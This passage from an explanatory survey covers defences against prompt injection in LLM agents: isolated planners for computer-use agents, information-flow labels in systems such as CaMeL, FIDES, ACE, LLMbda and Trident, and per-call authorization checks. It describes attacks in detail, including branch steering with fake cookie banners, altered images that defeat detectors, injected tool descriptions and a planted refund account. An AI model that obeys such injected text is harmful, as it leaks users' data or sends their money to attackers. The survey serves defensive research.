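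Foerster and colleagues call this guarantee control-flow integrity. The planner alone determines which functions run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee does not cover data flow, so an attacker may still influence the summary that Alice receives. CaMeL's checks in the last step address part of that problem. Foerster and colleagues left them out of their version because the checks depend on what an action means, and a click has no fixed meaning.

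### Why these agents seem to need constant observation

A call to an email tool specifies a recipient and a message, but a click consists only of screen coordinates. Piet and colleagues point out that a click at the same coordinates can open a product page, submit a purchase or delete an item, depending on the page. Many buttons appear only after an earlier click.

Computer-use agents usually take a new screenshot after every action and let the model choose the next one. This exposes the model to any hostile advertisement or forum post on the screen just as it decides what to do. Isolating the planner prevents this exposure but also removes the feedback the agent relies on.

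Foerster and colleagues' solution is for the planner to predict what might be on the screen. A browser may or may not be open, for example, and a website may or may not show a cookie banner. The planner can write a branch for each possibility, and the interpreter selects one during the run. The planner writes the whole plan once, before anything looks at the screen, so they call this single-shot planning. Each part of the plan follows three steps:

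- **Observe.** The quarantined model, which can read images as well as text, describes the screen. The program can also fetch the page's text.
- **Verify.** Another model call compares that observation with a prediction in the plan, such as "a cookie popup is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
- **Act.** The interpreter follows the branch for that answer and clicks or types.

The researchers noticed this sequence in successful plans and wrote it into the planner's standing instructions. They also added routines that most browser tasks need, such as recovering from a failed click. The improved agent completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 for an agent with generic instructions and no verification function.

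### A plan for a possible cookie banner

In one test, the user's request was "Browse the natural products database", and the browser was already showing the website Drugs.com. The planner, GPT-5, did not know this. Its program first checks whether the screen shows a website, the desktop or an empty browser page. It then deals with a possible cookie banner:

1. The program fetches a list of the elements on the page.
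2. A verification call checks whether the list includes a cookie or privacy popup with a button for accepting it.
3. If the answer is anything other than OK, the program skips the cookie routine.
4. If the answer is OK, the program tries four descriptions of the button, including one labelled "Accept all" and one that simply dismisses the notice. For each description, it searches the screenshot and then, if necessary, the page's text elements.
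5. When a search returns coordinates, the program clicks there. If the click fails, it tries the next description.

GPT-5 receives no information about whether there was a banner. The program then looks for the website's own search box, and searches the wider web if the results seem irrelevant. It repeats the cookie routine on the search results page and on the site it finally reaches.

Cookie banners are easy to anticipate because they look much the same everywhere, but a site's layout is harder to guess. The page the user wanted was several links deep on Drugs.com, under a list of drug categories. Gemini 3 Pro's plan for the same task had too few branches and quickly turned to a web search for databases the model already knew. Foerster and colleagues had to add to the planner's instructions some general advice about exploring a site before leaving it.

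### What the OSWorld figures compare

OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 computer tasks in programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Foerster and colleagues report that, on this benchmark, their design retains up to 57 per cent of the performance of frontier models and improves that of small open models by up to 19 per cent. The two figures have different baselines, and in both comparisons the isolated agent gets more attempts than the undefended one.

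| Model and tasks | Undefended, one attempt | Isolated planner, first attempt | Isolated planner, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the tasks it had solved alone | 109 of 109 | 31 of 109 | 62 of 109 within five |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on the tasks that can be scored automatically | 60 of 339 | 51 of 339 | 77 of 339 within three |

The 57 per cent is the 62 tasks divided by the 109 that Claude solved without isolation. On the first attempt, the share was only 28 per cent. The researchers also stopped the undefended Claude after 15 steps, which weakened it. It scored 37.7 per cent on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1 per cent with 50 steps.

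The 19 per cent is a relative gain. The score of UI-TARS, a small open model, rose by 4.6 percentage points, from 24.4 to 29.0 per cent. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld automatically counts as successes. With one attempt each, the isolated agent solved fewer tasks than the undefended one, so the gain came from the extra attempts. The isolated agent also had a separate planning model.

Counting a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds is reasonable for comparing plans in a test environment. But it assumes that someone can pick out the successful attempt, and on a real computer, a failed attempt may already have changed a file or submitted a form.

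Later studies compared agents on more equal terms. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built COBRA, a related system that also plans before it observes. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 and COBRA up to five attempts at each of 361 tasks from a version of OSWorld with added tools. Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0 per cent of the tasks on its own and 38.8 per cent when it filled both model roles in COBRA.

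*Secure-CUA* (Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much greater loss of performance. Foerster and colleagues' design completed an average of 13.17 per cent of 400 WebArena tasks, while undefended agents completed 55.12 per cent. Part of the gap may be because the isolated design still used GPT-5 for planning, while the undefended agents used newer models, such as Claude Opus 5. Even so, a company should not expect to keep 57 per cent of its agent's performance on a single attempt.

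The choice of planner affects success more than the choice of quarantined model, which reads the screen. Foerster and colleagues tested agents with three quarantined models of very different sizes on the same 60 tasks, and all three agents succeeded on 65 to 68 per cent within five attempts. When they compared nine planners on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12, Grok-4 solved 10 and no other planner solved more than six. The sample is small, but the results support their expectation that better reasoning models will make isolated agents more useful.

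### The size and cost of a plan

Plans for screen tasks are much larger than plans for AgentDojo, where each tool has a clear purpose and returns structured data. Foerster and colleagues compared 242 AgentDojo plans with 886 OSWorld plans of each kind.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo | OSWorld, generic instructions | OSWorld, observe-verify-act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
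| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

The count includes every tool call written in the plan, and roughly half of the steps in an observe-verify-act plan are fallbacks that a given run never uses. The comparison with AgentDojo also involves different tasks, so the eightfold difference in tool calls reflects the difficulty of working through a screen as well as the planner's caution.

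Writing one long plan still uses far fewer tokens than consulting the planner at every step. Foerster and colleagues compared the two approaches on 17 tasks. For the step-by-step approach, they used an adapted version of FIDES, a system whose planner chooses one action at a time without seeing most results. The undefended agent used 1.8 million tokens, the single-plan agent 3.4 million (1.88 times as many as the undefended agent), and the FIDES version 53.6 million (29.6 times as many). The FIDES version uses so many because it sends the planner the full history again at every step.

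Both ratios are multiples of the undefended total, so the single plan increased token use by 88 per cent. The ratios may overstate the token use of one attempt, because the defended agents had up to five attempts at tasks that UI-TARS had already solved in one. At commercial prices, the single-plan runs cost $5.40 and the FIDES runs $76.07. The undefended agent had no such charges because UI-TARS ran on the researchers' own machines.

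A different baseline can reverse the result. In the WebArena tests by Choudhary and colleagues, the undefended agents were large models that processed every new page themselves. The single-plan design used about half as many tokens as those agents but took nearly three times as long.

### Branch steering

An attacker can exploit the branches that help a plan handle an unknown screen. A false report from the quarantined model can send the plan down a branch meant for another situation, as with the program that approves bad code in Piet and colleagues' example. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

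For example, the program's own cookie routine may click on an advertisement disguised as a cookie banner, which takes the browser to the attacker's website. The attacker adds no instruction or action, because the planner had already included the click in the plan.

The possible harm depends on what else the plan contains. An attacker may need only one false observation to send the browser to the wrong site, during a routine that most plans include. To steal money, the attacker needs a plan that already makes a payment and must mislead the quarantined model at least twice in consistent ways, for instance about the recipient field and the confirmation button. Stealing data requires a plan that reads something and sends something. A request to look up a drug is therefore less exposed than a request to pay a bill.

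An attacker can also cause harm without changing which branch the program takes. Choudhary and colleagues asked the single-plan agent to upvote a particular forum post. Misleading text on the page made the quarantined model return the location of another post's downvote button. The program followed the intended branch and ran the intended click command, but clicked the wrong button in four of five runs.

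Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark to measure branch steering and related attacks. In the 74 cases they could run on both agents, attacks succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time against Foerster and colleagues' design and 90.5 per cent against an undefended agent, so isolating the planner gave almost no protection. The design worked against the attacks it was meant to stop, blocking every one in 51 prompt injection cases from another benchmark, OS-Harm.

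### How far the cross-checks helped

Foerster and colleagues tested two ways to catch false observations. In the first, another model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying structure, which may label part of the page as an advertisement. In the second, a model from a different supplier also examines the screenshot. The run stops if either check finds something suspicious.

| Check | Fake cookie banners flagged | Harmless tasks wrongly flagged |
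|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Second model examining the screenshot | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

The second check was tested against a harder attack, in which the advertisement could also change what the page structure showed, so the detection rates do not show which check is better. The rates are also imprecise because each check had only ten attack runs. Neither check comes close to blocking every attack.

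All but one of the false alarms involved a genuine cookie banner, and in the other the checker mistook a spreadsheet cell for a malicious overlay. Each check wrongly flagged three of the eight harmless Chrome tasks, which would make a browsing agent frustrating to use. With both checks running, the agent used about 6.6 times as many tokens as the undefended one.

An altered image defeated both checks, even when the researchers set them to favour security and accept many false alarms. The image made the quarantined model choose the wrong link and give a plausible reason for it. Both checks rely on a model to recognise an attack, which is also the basic weakness of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke.

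Some of the cookie attacks failed independently of the checks, because the plan searched only for buttons and the advertisement could contain only an image. Foerster and colleagues suggest narrower searches of this kind as a direction for future defences.

### Limits for each branch

Zingrillo and colleagues assume that an attacker may influence which branch of the plan runs, so their system, COBRA, limits what each branch can do. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model annotates every branch with the websites, operations and values that branch may use. During the run, ordinary code checks the network request that a click produces, which is easier to check than the click itself because it specifies an operation.

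For example, a user might ask an agent to comment on an issue on GitLab, a site for sharing source code. The plan permits the request that posts a comment. If a hostile page leads the agent to try to add an access key to the user's repository instead, the code blocks that request, even though it goes to the same website.

COBRA blocked all 199 attacks in its designers' benchmark. It retained 97 per cent of the earlier design's success on harmless tasks and wrongly blocked something in four of 138 harmless runs. The full protection depends on a trusted description of each website's operations. Without one, the code can only restrict which sites the agent contacts. In a test on another benchmark, all 14 attacks that stayed on a permitted site succeeded without the descriptions, and none succeeded with them.

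A model still writes the limits, and it can get them wrong. Of 30 sets of limits that the researchers checked by hand, 28 were correct, one was too strict and one allowed an operation the user had not authorised. The code also can't enforce a spending limit if the price appears on the screen but not in the request. COBRA is meant to ask the user when the plan needs an important value that neither the user nor a trusted source has supplied, and it did so in 20 of 22 such cases.

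### Letting the planner see part of the screen

A planner may not need to be isolated from the whole page. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) hides only the parts that outsiders can write. The planner receives the site's own menus and buttons, with labelled placeholders for comments or advertisements. It can query a quarantined model about the hidden text but, as in Jacob and colleagues' design, the answer cannot be free text.

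On ten test websites, agents with this protection performed about as well as undefended ones, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. No attack from a strengthened set succeeded. However, the guarantee depends on someone labelling the page correctly. Nikolić and colleagues labelled real sites by hand and needed 15 to 30 rules for each.

Choudhary and colleagues combine masking with planning in Secure-CUA. At each step, the planner looks at the masked page and writes a small program for the next action before anything reads the hidden text. For example, if a shop owner wants to copy a customer's review into a product's description field, the program specifies the field, and only the words to type come from the review. A separate model then locates the field on the masked page, so hostile text cannot misdirect the click.

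Secure-CUA completed 53.55 per cent of the WebArena tasks, compared with 55.12 per cent for the undefended agents, and took about three times as long. The researchers measured its usefulness without attacks, so the case for its security rests on a proof, which assumes that labels are correct and that buttons and fields are located accurately. One of the four websites needed 123 labelling entries. This approach seems clearly preferable to a fully blind planner where a site has reliable labels, though on an unfamiliar site a blind planner has the advantage of needing none.

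### When the data has to decide the steps

Foerster and colleagues argue that screen tasks depend less on new information than they appear to, because a planner can often anticipate what it will find. But for some requests, the steps are specified in a document. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager has forwarded a caterer's email, and the user asks an agent to handle the caterer's requests and pay the invoice. An agent following a fixed plan would ignore a false instruction to pay a new bank account, but it could not finish the job, as with the boss's email that Piet and colleagues describe.

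*Trident* lets the planner revise its plan but limits how much information from untrusted text can reach it. The planner can query a quarantined model for answers from a fixed set, and code counts the information in each answer against a budget. A yes-or-no answer uses one bit. A second budget covers signals such as failed queries. If the two budgets allow ten bits in total, an attacker can choose among at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, courses of action. A policy written before the agent reads the email must also permit each action, unless the user approves an exception within the administrator's limits.

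On a new benchmark of such tasks, this design completed 54 to 74 per cent of them under attack, depending on the model. No tested attack succeeded when a person reviewed the doubtful actions. The caterer request is manageable because it names the sender, the event and the account to pay from. If the user says only "Do what Jane's email says", no policy can always separate what the user wants from what an attacker has added.

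## Tracking where data came from: information-flow systems and their proofs

An agent that follows a fixed plan still passes values, such as a summary, an address or an amount, from untrusted sources to its tools. CaMeL checks these values using a form of information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s in which software labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data may go.

### Two labels on every value

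An integrity label records who could have written a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. A more detailed confidentiality label lists the permitted readers.

When software combines two values, the result takes on the restrictions of both. It is untrusted if either value was untrusted, and only people allowed to read both values may read it. Labels ordered this way form a lattice, in which T ⊑ U means that trusted (T) data may flow into an untrusted (U) place. Untrusted data can't flow into a trusted place unless someone deliberately relabels it.

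*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an agent that summarises recent emails about a project and sends the summary to the user's manager. Suppose the user is Priya and her manager is Omar. Priya's colleague Lena has emailed them both an update. An outside supplier has also emailed them both, and that email contains a hidden instruction to forward Priya's mail to another address.

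| Value | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's request, which names Omar | Trusted | Anyone |
| Lena's update | Trusted | Priya, Omar, Lena |
| The supplier's email | Untrusted | Priya, Omar, the supplier |
| A summary of both emails | Untrusted | Priya, Omar |

A rule for the email tool could require that the decision to send and the choice of recipient depend only on trusted data, and that every recipient be allowed to read the message. Sending the summary to Omar passes, because Priya chose him and he is allowed to read both emails. Forwarding it to the address in the supplier's email fails both requirements, so the code can block it without recognising the injection.

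The rule would also block the message to Omar if the planner had read the supplier's email, because the planner's prompt and every decision it made afterwards would then be untrusted. NVIDIA's session-wide mark has the same effect. Labels on individual values are more useful if untrusted text stays out of the planner's prompt.

### FIDES: labels in a planner

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built FIDES to do this while still letting the planner choose one step at a time. It would handle Priya's request roughly as follows:

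1. The planner asks for the recent emails, and the email tool returns them with labels.
2. Both emails would add restrictions to the planner's prompt, so FIDES stores them as variables and shows the planner only their names. It would show public, trusted data directly.
3. The planner asks a quarantined model to summarise the two variables. FIDES stores the summary under the combined label.
4. The planner asks to send the summary to Omar. Ordinary code compares the labels with the policy and then runs the call.

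Sometimes the planner needs the contents of a variable, such as when a user asks an agent to complete today's tasks from a to-do list. It can read the variable into its prompt, but the prompt then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may block later calls. It can also query the quarantined model, whose answer must fit a fixed format. FIDES records the format in the label, so a policy can allow a yes-or-no answer based on untrusted data and still block free text.

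With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding the data was not enough by itself. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used OpenAI's o1.

That basic planner had to obey the same policies, so the comparison doesn't show how much work the policies prevent. *Trident* reports a later test on AgentDojo without attacks, in which FIDES completed 25.8 per cent of tasks with GPT-4.1 and 38.1 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Undefended agents completed 82.5 and 86.6 per cent. When the researchers approved every call that FIDES referred to the user, it completed 50.5 and 84.5 per cent. Microsoft considers FIDES ready for developers and added it to Agent Framework,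 its toolkit for building agents, in May 2026 (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026).

### ACE: checking a plan before it runs

FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, whereas *ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, assumes that an attacker may have published some of the user's apps, including their descriptions. In the paper's example, a user asks for the fare between two streets and has two taxi apps, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description includes an instruction to the planner to leave MetroHail out. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates apps from one another, followed this instruction because its planner read the descriptions.

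ACE avoids the problem by dividing the work into three phases:

1. An abstract planner reads only the user's request. It invents the functions it needs, such as "DocumentLoader" and "TextSummarizer", and writes a program that uses them. It does not know which apps are installed.
2. A concrete planner matches each invented function to an installed app. It considers each pairing separately, so QuickRide's description cannot affect the decision about MetroHail. Code then checks the labels throughout the completed program.
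3. Code runs the program, with each app in its own isolated environment.

ACE checks the labels before any app runs. In one example, a plan loads the user's bank details and emails them. The details are labelled "financial", but the email app has clearance only for "personal" data, so ACE rejects the plan.

Checking the whole program also reveals leaks that take several steps. Suppose a loop sends a variable over the network and then fills it with bank details. The details aren't sent until the second pass. ACE finds this leak because it repeats its analysis of the loop until the labels stop changing. It also treats anything a program sets inside a branch as dependent on the branch's condition.

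In 1,054 cases from the InjecAgent benchmark, no injection made ACE run an attacker's app. In 2,000 trials on another benchmark, ACE ran an attacker's app three times, each time because the app suited the user's request. These tests are weak evidence of ACE's usefulness, because their apps are simulated and nobody checks the output. On a separate test of tool use, ACE got at least 80 per cent of final results right with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

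Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their privacy checks sound, because ACE's plans use a restricted form of Python, and Python's behaviour is too complex to analyse formally. They suggest designing a language for which such a proof is possible.

### Noninterference

*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) presents a language of this kind, the LLMbda calculus, where "calculus" means a very small programming language with exact rules. LLMbda programs can prompt a model, start or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Each value's label is a set that may contain U for untrusted, S for secret, both or neither. Combining two values combines their sets.

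They prove a property called noninterference, which means that changing data an observer may not see does not change anything the observer can see. For secrets, a different bank balance must not change a public message. The same definition works for integrity, with an "observer" who sees only trusted values. Replacing the supplier's email with any other text must not change any value still labelled as trusted.

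Two features of agents complicate the definition. Models answer partly at random, so it has to compare probabilities. A program may also fail to finish, for instance because a policy check stops it, and the definition allows hidden data to influence that. Garby and colleagues therefore call the property termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, or TIPNI. For an observer at level m, it says:

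If C₀ ∼ₘ C₁ and e₀ ∼ₘ e₁, then ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ

- C₀ and C₁ are two versions of the conversation so far, and e₀ and e₁ are two versions of the program and its data.
- The sign ∼ₘ means that the observer cannot tell the two versions apart.
- The label pc records which data has influenced the program's decisions up to that point.
- The double brackets stand for the probabilities of the final results, as far as the observer can distinguish them.
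- The sign ⌣ means that the two sets of probabilities are compatible. Some third set, adding up to no more than 1, must be at least as large as both of them for every result.

Suppose that when the supplier's email is harmless, an agent writes to Omar in 90 per cent of runs and fails to finish in the rest. When the email is hostile, it writes to Omar in 80 per cent and fails to finish in 20 per cent. These outcomes are compatible because the hostile email only stopped more runs from finishing. If the agent instead deleted a file in that 20 per cent of runs, the third set would need at least 90 per cent for writing to Omar and 20 per cent for the deletion. Those add up to 110 per cent, so the outcomes are incompatible and the agent violates TIPNI.

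If a program always finishes, compatible outcomes must be identical. If it might not finish, the statistical distance between them (a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) is at most the average of the two probabilities of not finishing.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem states that every LLMbda program satisfies TIPNI for every observer. It holds even for programs that run code written by a model that an attacker controls. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a proof assistant, and proved that the interpreter that calls the model follows the language's rules. By comparison, the theorem for FIDES covers one fixed agent loop, and its confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover secrets that leak through the choice of steps.

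The theorem is about labels, so it protects a real agent only if the developer labels every data source correctly and puts a label check in front of every sensitive tool. The calculus also assumes that all data sources are part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation. Their correctness proof for the interpreter assumes that the model's replies follow fixed probabilities for each conversation.

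Some tasks need an exception. An agent might sort a stranger's email into a category and use the category as the subject of its reply, although the email tool accepts only trusted subjects. An LLMbda program can "endorse" the category, which relabels it as trusted. If the program accepts only eight categories, the attacker controls at most three bits of information. A second theorem shows that an attacker cannot use endorsement to leak secrets. This guarantee does not extend to integrity, because endorsement deliberately weakens it.

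Garby and colleagues tested an agent written in LLMbda on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill by following the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent's plan had endorsed the file. Without endorsement, the labels block this attack but also the user's genuine payment.

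Labels account for only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan would never use, so planning before reading was usually enough to stop it.

With GPT-5.2 and no attack, the LLMbda agent completed 36 of 48 runs. CaMeL completed 32 without its policies and 18 with them. This comparison favours LLMbda, because its agent enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data.

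### Two leaks in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues also found two ways for information to escape CaMeL's tracking. One involves branches that depend on a secret. If a program changes a variable inside such a branch, CaMeL marks the variable as secret. If the program skips the branch, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. A later step can then treat the variable as public and pass that information on.

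Researchers have known since the 1970s that a program can leak a secret through its choice of branch. An interpreter that follows a single run cannot label the changes that the other branch would have made. ACE looks for such leaks by analysing both branches in advance. LLMbda stops a program when a secret condition would cause it to add to a public conversation.

The other leak comes from retries. When a policy check blocks a run, ordinary Python code outside CaMeL's interpreter starts another attempt. The check's result may depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. TIPNI also allows a small leak of this kind in a single run, but unlimited retries could reveal the whole secret. The LLMbda agent instead tests its plan on an artificial copy of the world and receives real data only once the plan works.

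Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), including Ilia Shumailov, who helped design CaMeL, respond to both criticisms in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They accept that their system, multi-CaMeL, has the branch problem because it builds on CaMeL's interpreter. Their security argument assumes that the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly, so a missed dependency could undermine the argument in practice. The retry leak does not affect multi-CaMeL, because it never retries a failed run.

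They also point out that CaMeL aims for a weaker property than noninterference, because control-flow integrity allows branch steering. Under noninterference, an action that an attacker chose by steering a branch would be labelled untrusted, and a tool that required trusted input would reject it.

### Labels lost between agents

Peters-Gill and colleagues mainly study what happens when several CaMeL agents work together. In their example, a user asks a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants. One agent reads the database and another sends messages. An attacker has hidden in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

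The coordinator's planner never receives this instruction, but its program pastes the summary into a request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it adds the attacker's email to its plan. The data leaks even though all three agents follow CaMeL's rules.

Multi-CaMeL prevents this by giving agents two channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data under variable names, and the receiving planner cannot read the values.

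Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacked tasks for each. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL separately lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and adding the two channels lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, running CaMeL separately lowered the share by 13.4 points, and adding the channels lowered it by another 0.85.

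### CaMeLoT: rules about a whole plan

CaMeL checks each call just before it runs, so it has no natural way to enforce a rule about what must happen later. For example, a company may require its security agent to resolve every incident ticket it opens or escalate it to a specialist team. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check such rules before the plan starts. They write them in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually":

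AG(create ticket ⇒ AF(resolve or escalate))

A means "on every path through the plan", G means "always" and F means "eventually". Under this rule, whenever the agent creates a ticket, every path from there must lead to resolving or escalating it.

CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a map of its possible steps, recording at each step which tools would already have run and which arguments are untrusted. A program called a model checker then searches all the paths for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of the path and prompts it for a corrected plan. This happens before any tool runs, so there are no actions to undo.

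CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of 28 CaMeL security policies for AgentDojo. The other six depended at least partly on facts known only at run time. After excluding 22 plans that failed the user's task under both systems, the two made the same decision on 59 of the remaining 75. Most of the disagreements arose because only CaMeL could check who was allowed to read a file. CaMeLoT therefore leaves those checks to CaMeL.

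Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote seven unsafe plans for a security agent. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose rules that go beyond what CaMeL can express, so this does not show that CaMeL performs badly at the tasks it was designed for. In another test, a hurried user told the agent to skip approval and isolate a computer immediately. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, so it can also guard against a user's mistakes.

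CaMeLoT can also reject safe plans. It treats data of uncertain origin as untrusted. It also ignores the conditions on loops and branches, so it may reject a plan because of a path that the program would never take.

### Trident's three models

CaMeLoT needs a complete plan, but an agent that handles a caterer's requests has to read the email before it knows all the steps. With ordinary labels, each answer from the email would make the planner's later decisions untrusted, and the policy would soon block everything. *Trident* uses labels for the values in tool calls and information budgets for what the planner learns.

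Trident adds a policy model to the planner and quarantined model. The policy model writes the task's permissions from the user's request, the tool descriptions and an administrator's root policy, which sets the outer limits for every task. It never receives the email or the planner's proposals, so an attacker cannot use them to get wider permissions. A reference monitor checks what all three models produce.

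In the caterer example, the policy allows one payment of up to $5,000 to an account in the company's vendor records. The monitor fills in the account number after the agent looks up the caterer. If the email gives a new account number, the monitor blocks payment to it. The policy lets the amount come from the email because no trusted record contains it.

The researchers used Lean to prove two theorems, neither of which depends on the models behaving well. The first is that every call that runs satisfies the root policy, including calls the user has approved. The second is that the budgets limit an attacker's choices if the trusted inputs, the user's responses and the models' random choices stay the same. With both budgets at zero, the attacker cannot change the agent's visible actions, which is a form of noninterference.

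These tests used ReplanInject, a benchmark of 45 tasks, most of which require the agent to adapt its plan to what it reads. The table gives the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the user's task.

| System | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% | 58.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 3.3% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% |

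Trident also prompts the user for approval about once per attacked run. When the user granted every request, attacks succeeded in 3.4 to 4.8 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Trident did worst on tasks where the email's contents determine which actions to take, completing 22 to 41 per cent of them under attack. It cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with at most $0.045 for an undefended agent.

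The researchers set the budgets too high to affect these results, so the protection came from hiding the text, enforcing the policy and asking the user. A typical run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and another 5 to 10 for signals such as failed queries. Even 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action, so the theorem's limit is loose at realistic budgets.

### What no proof covers

A proof can show that software enforces its policy, but the policy may still be wrong. One of 909 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Trident with the open model gpt-oss-120b, even when the user was careful. The attacker wanted the agent to visit a web page. The root policy for Slack tasks allowed any task to do that without approval, so the monitor worked as designed when it allowed the visit.

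Labels can also be wrong from the start. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, but the attacker in the job-applicant case hid an instruction in a company's database. If applicants fill in their own details, a developer who labels the whole database as trusted lets every applicant instruct the agent. A bug can also cause mislabelling. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL treated an untrusted value as trusted once a program had inserted it into longer text. Trident reduces this risk by treating as untrusted every source that the administrator has not declared safe, and anything that earlier agent tasks have written.

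Even with correct labels and a sensible policy, an attacker can put false information where the policy allows untrusted data. The supplier can lie about the project in an email, and Priya's agent will pass the lie on to Omar. A caterer whose account is on file can send an inflated invoice for $4,900, and Trident's rule will allow the payment. A lower cap would reduce the loss, but only someone who knows what the caterer delivered can tell whether the amount is right. The false bill that fooled the LLMbda agent was a similar case. The same attack had already appeared in CaMeL's own tests, and CaMeL's threat model excludes it.

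## Checking permission at each tool call

Data labels can show that an account number came from a stranger's email. Many agents run without such labels, but their software must still allow or block each payment. Often the software checks only whether the agent is allowed to use the payment tool, which leaves the model to choose who gets paid.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a similar gap caused an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. When a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

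The compiler had the right to change the billing file, and the operating system checked nothing else. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acted with authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. His solution was to combine a file's name and the permission to use it in one object, called a capability. The user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file, but couldn't have given it one for the billing file without having one.

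An agent that issues refunds is in the same position as the compiler. It has the company's authority to pay out money, and it takes the refund details from text that a stranger may have written. NCC Group's advice to let code fill in the account number is close to Hardy's solution, because the model then doesn't choose the account.

### Permission for a tool and permission for a call

Suppose a support agent has to refund a customer $40 for a broken kettle, but an attacker has planted an instruction in the order notes that makes the model enter the attacker's account number instead of the customer's. The altered call uses the same tool as the correct one, requests the same amount and also contains a valid account number. A tool-level check allows it because the agent is permitted to issue refunds. A call-level check can block it, and still allow the correct refund, by checking whether this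 amount may go to this account.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, June 2026) examines which of these checks developers get by default from three toolkits for building agents. The "capability gates" of the title are tool-level checks, not capabilities in Hardy's sense. The study covers the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe.

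- LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. Developers can add a human approval step, but it is not the default.
- LlamaIndex also looks up the name and runs the tool. If the name doesn't exist, the model gets an error message, but the software does not treat the request as a security event.
- Stripe's toolkit limits which actions are available, and the developer can restrict the agent's key. Within those limits, the toolkit passes on whatever amount, customer or web address the model supplies.

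By default, none of the three compares the values in a call with a policy. Mellafe Zuvic regards this as a design that leaves the check to the developer, and does not report it as a vulnerability. The study did not cover Stripe's own servers, which may check more. The default is still risky for a developer who assumes a list of tools is enough. In a related test of 27 models, the cheaper ones attempted an unauthorised call 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 19 per cent for the flagship models.

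### A decision point and an enforcement point

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, has two parts. The policy decision point is a function that receives a proposed call and returns "allow" or "deny". The policy enforcement point is the code that every call must pass through, and it runs the tool only if the answer is "allow". A company can put the same decision function inside the agent's software, in a proxy beside it or in a central gateway. The decision takes these steps:

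1. Deny the call if the policy does not list the tool.
2. Deny it if a restricted argument, such as an account number, is not on the list of approved values.
3. For a payment, deny it unless the amount is a finite number between zero and the limit.
4. If the action must not happen twice, deny it unless trusted software has supplied an identifier for the request.
5. Allow the call only if it has passed every check, and treat any error as a denial.

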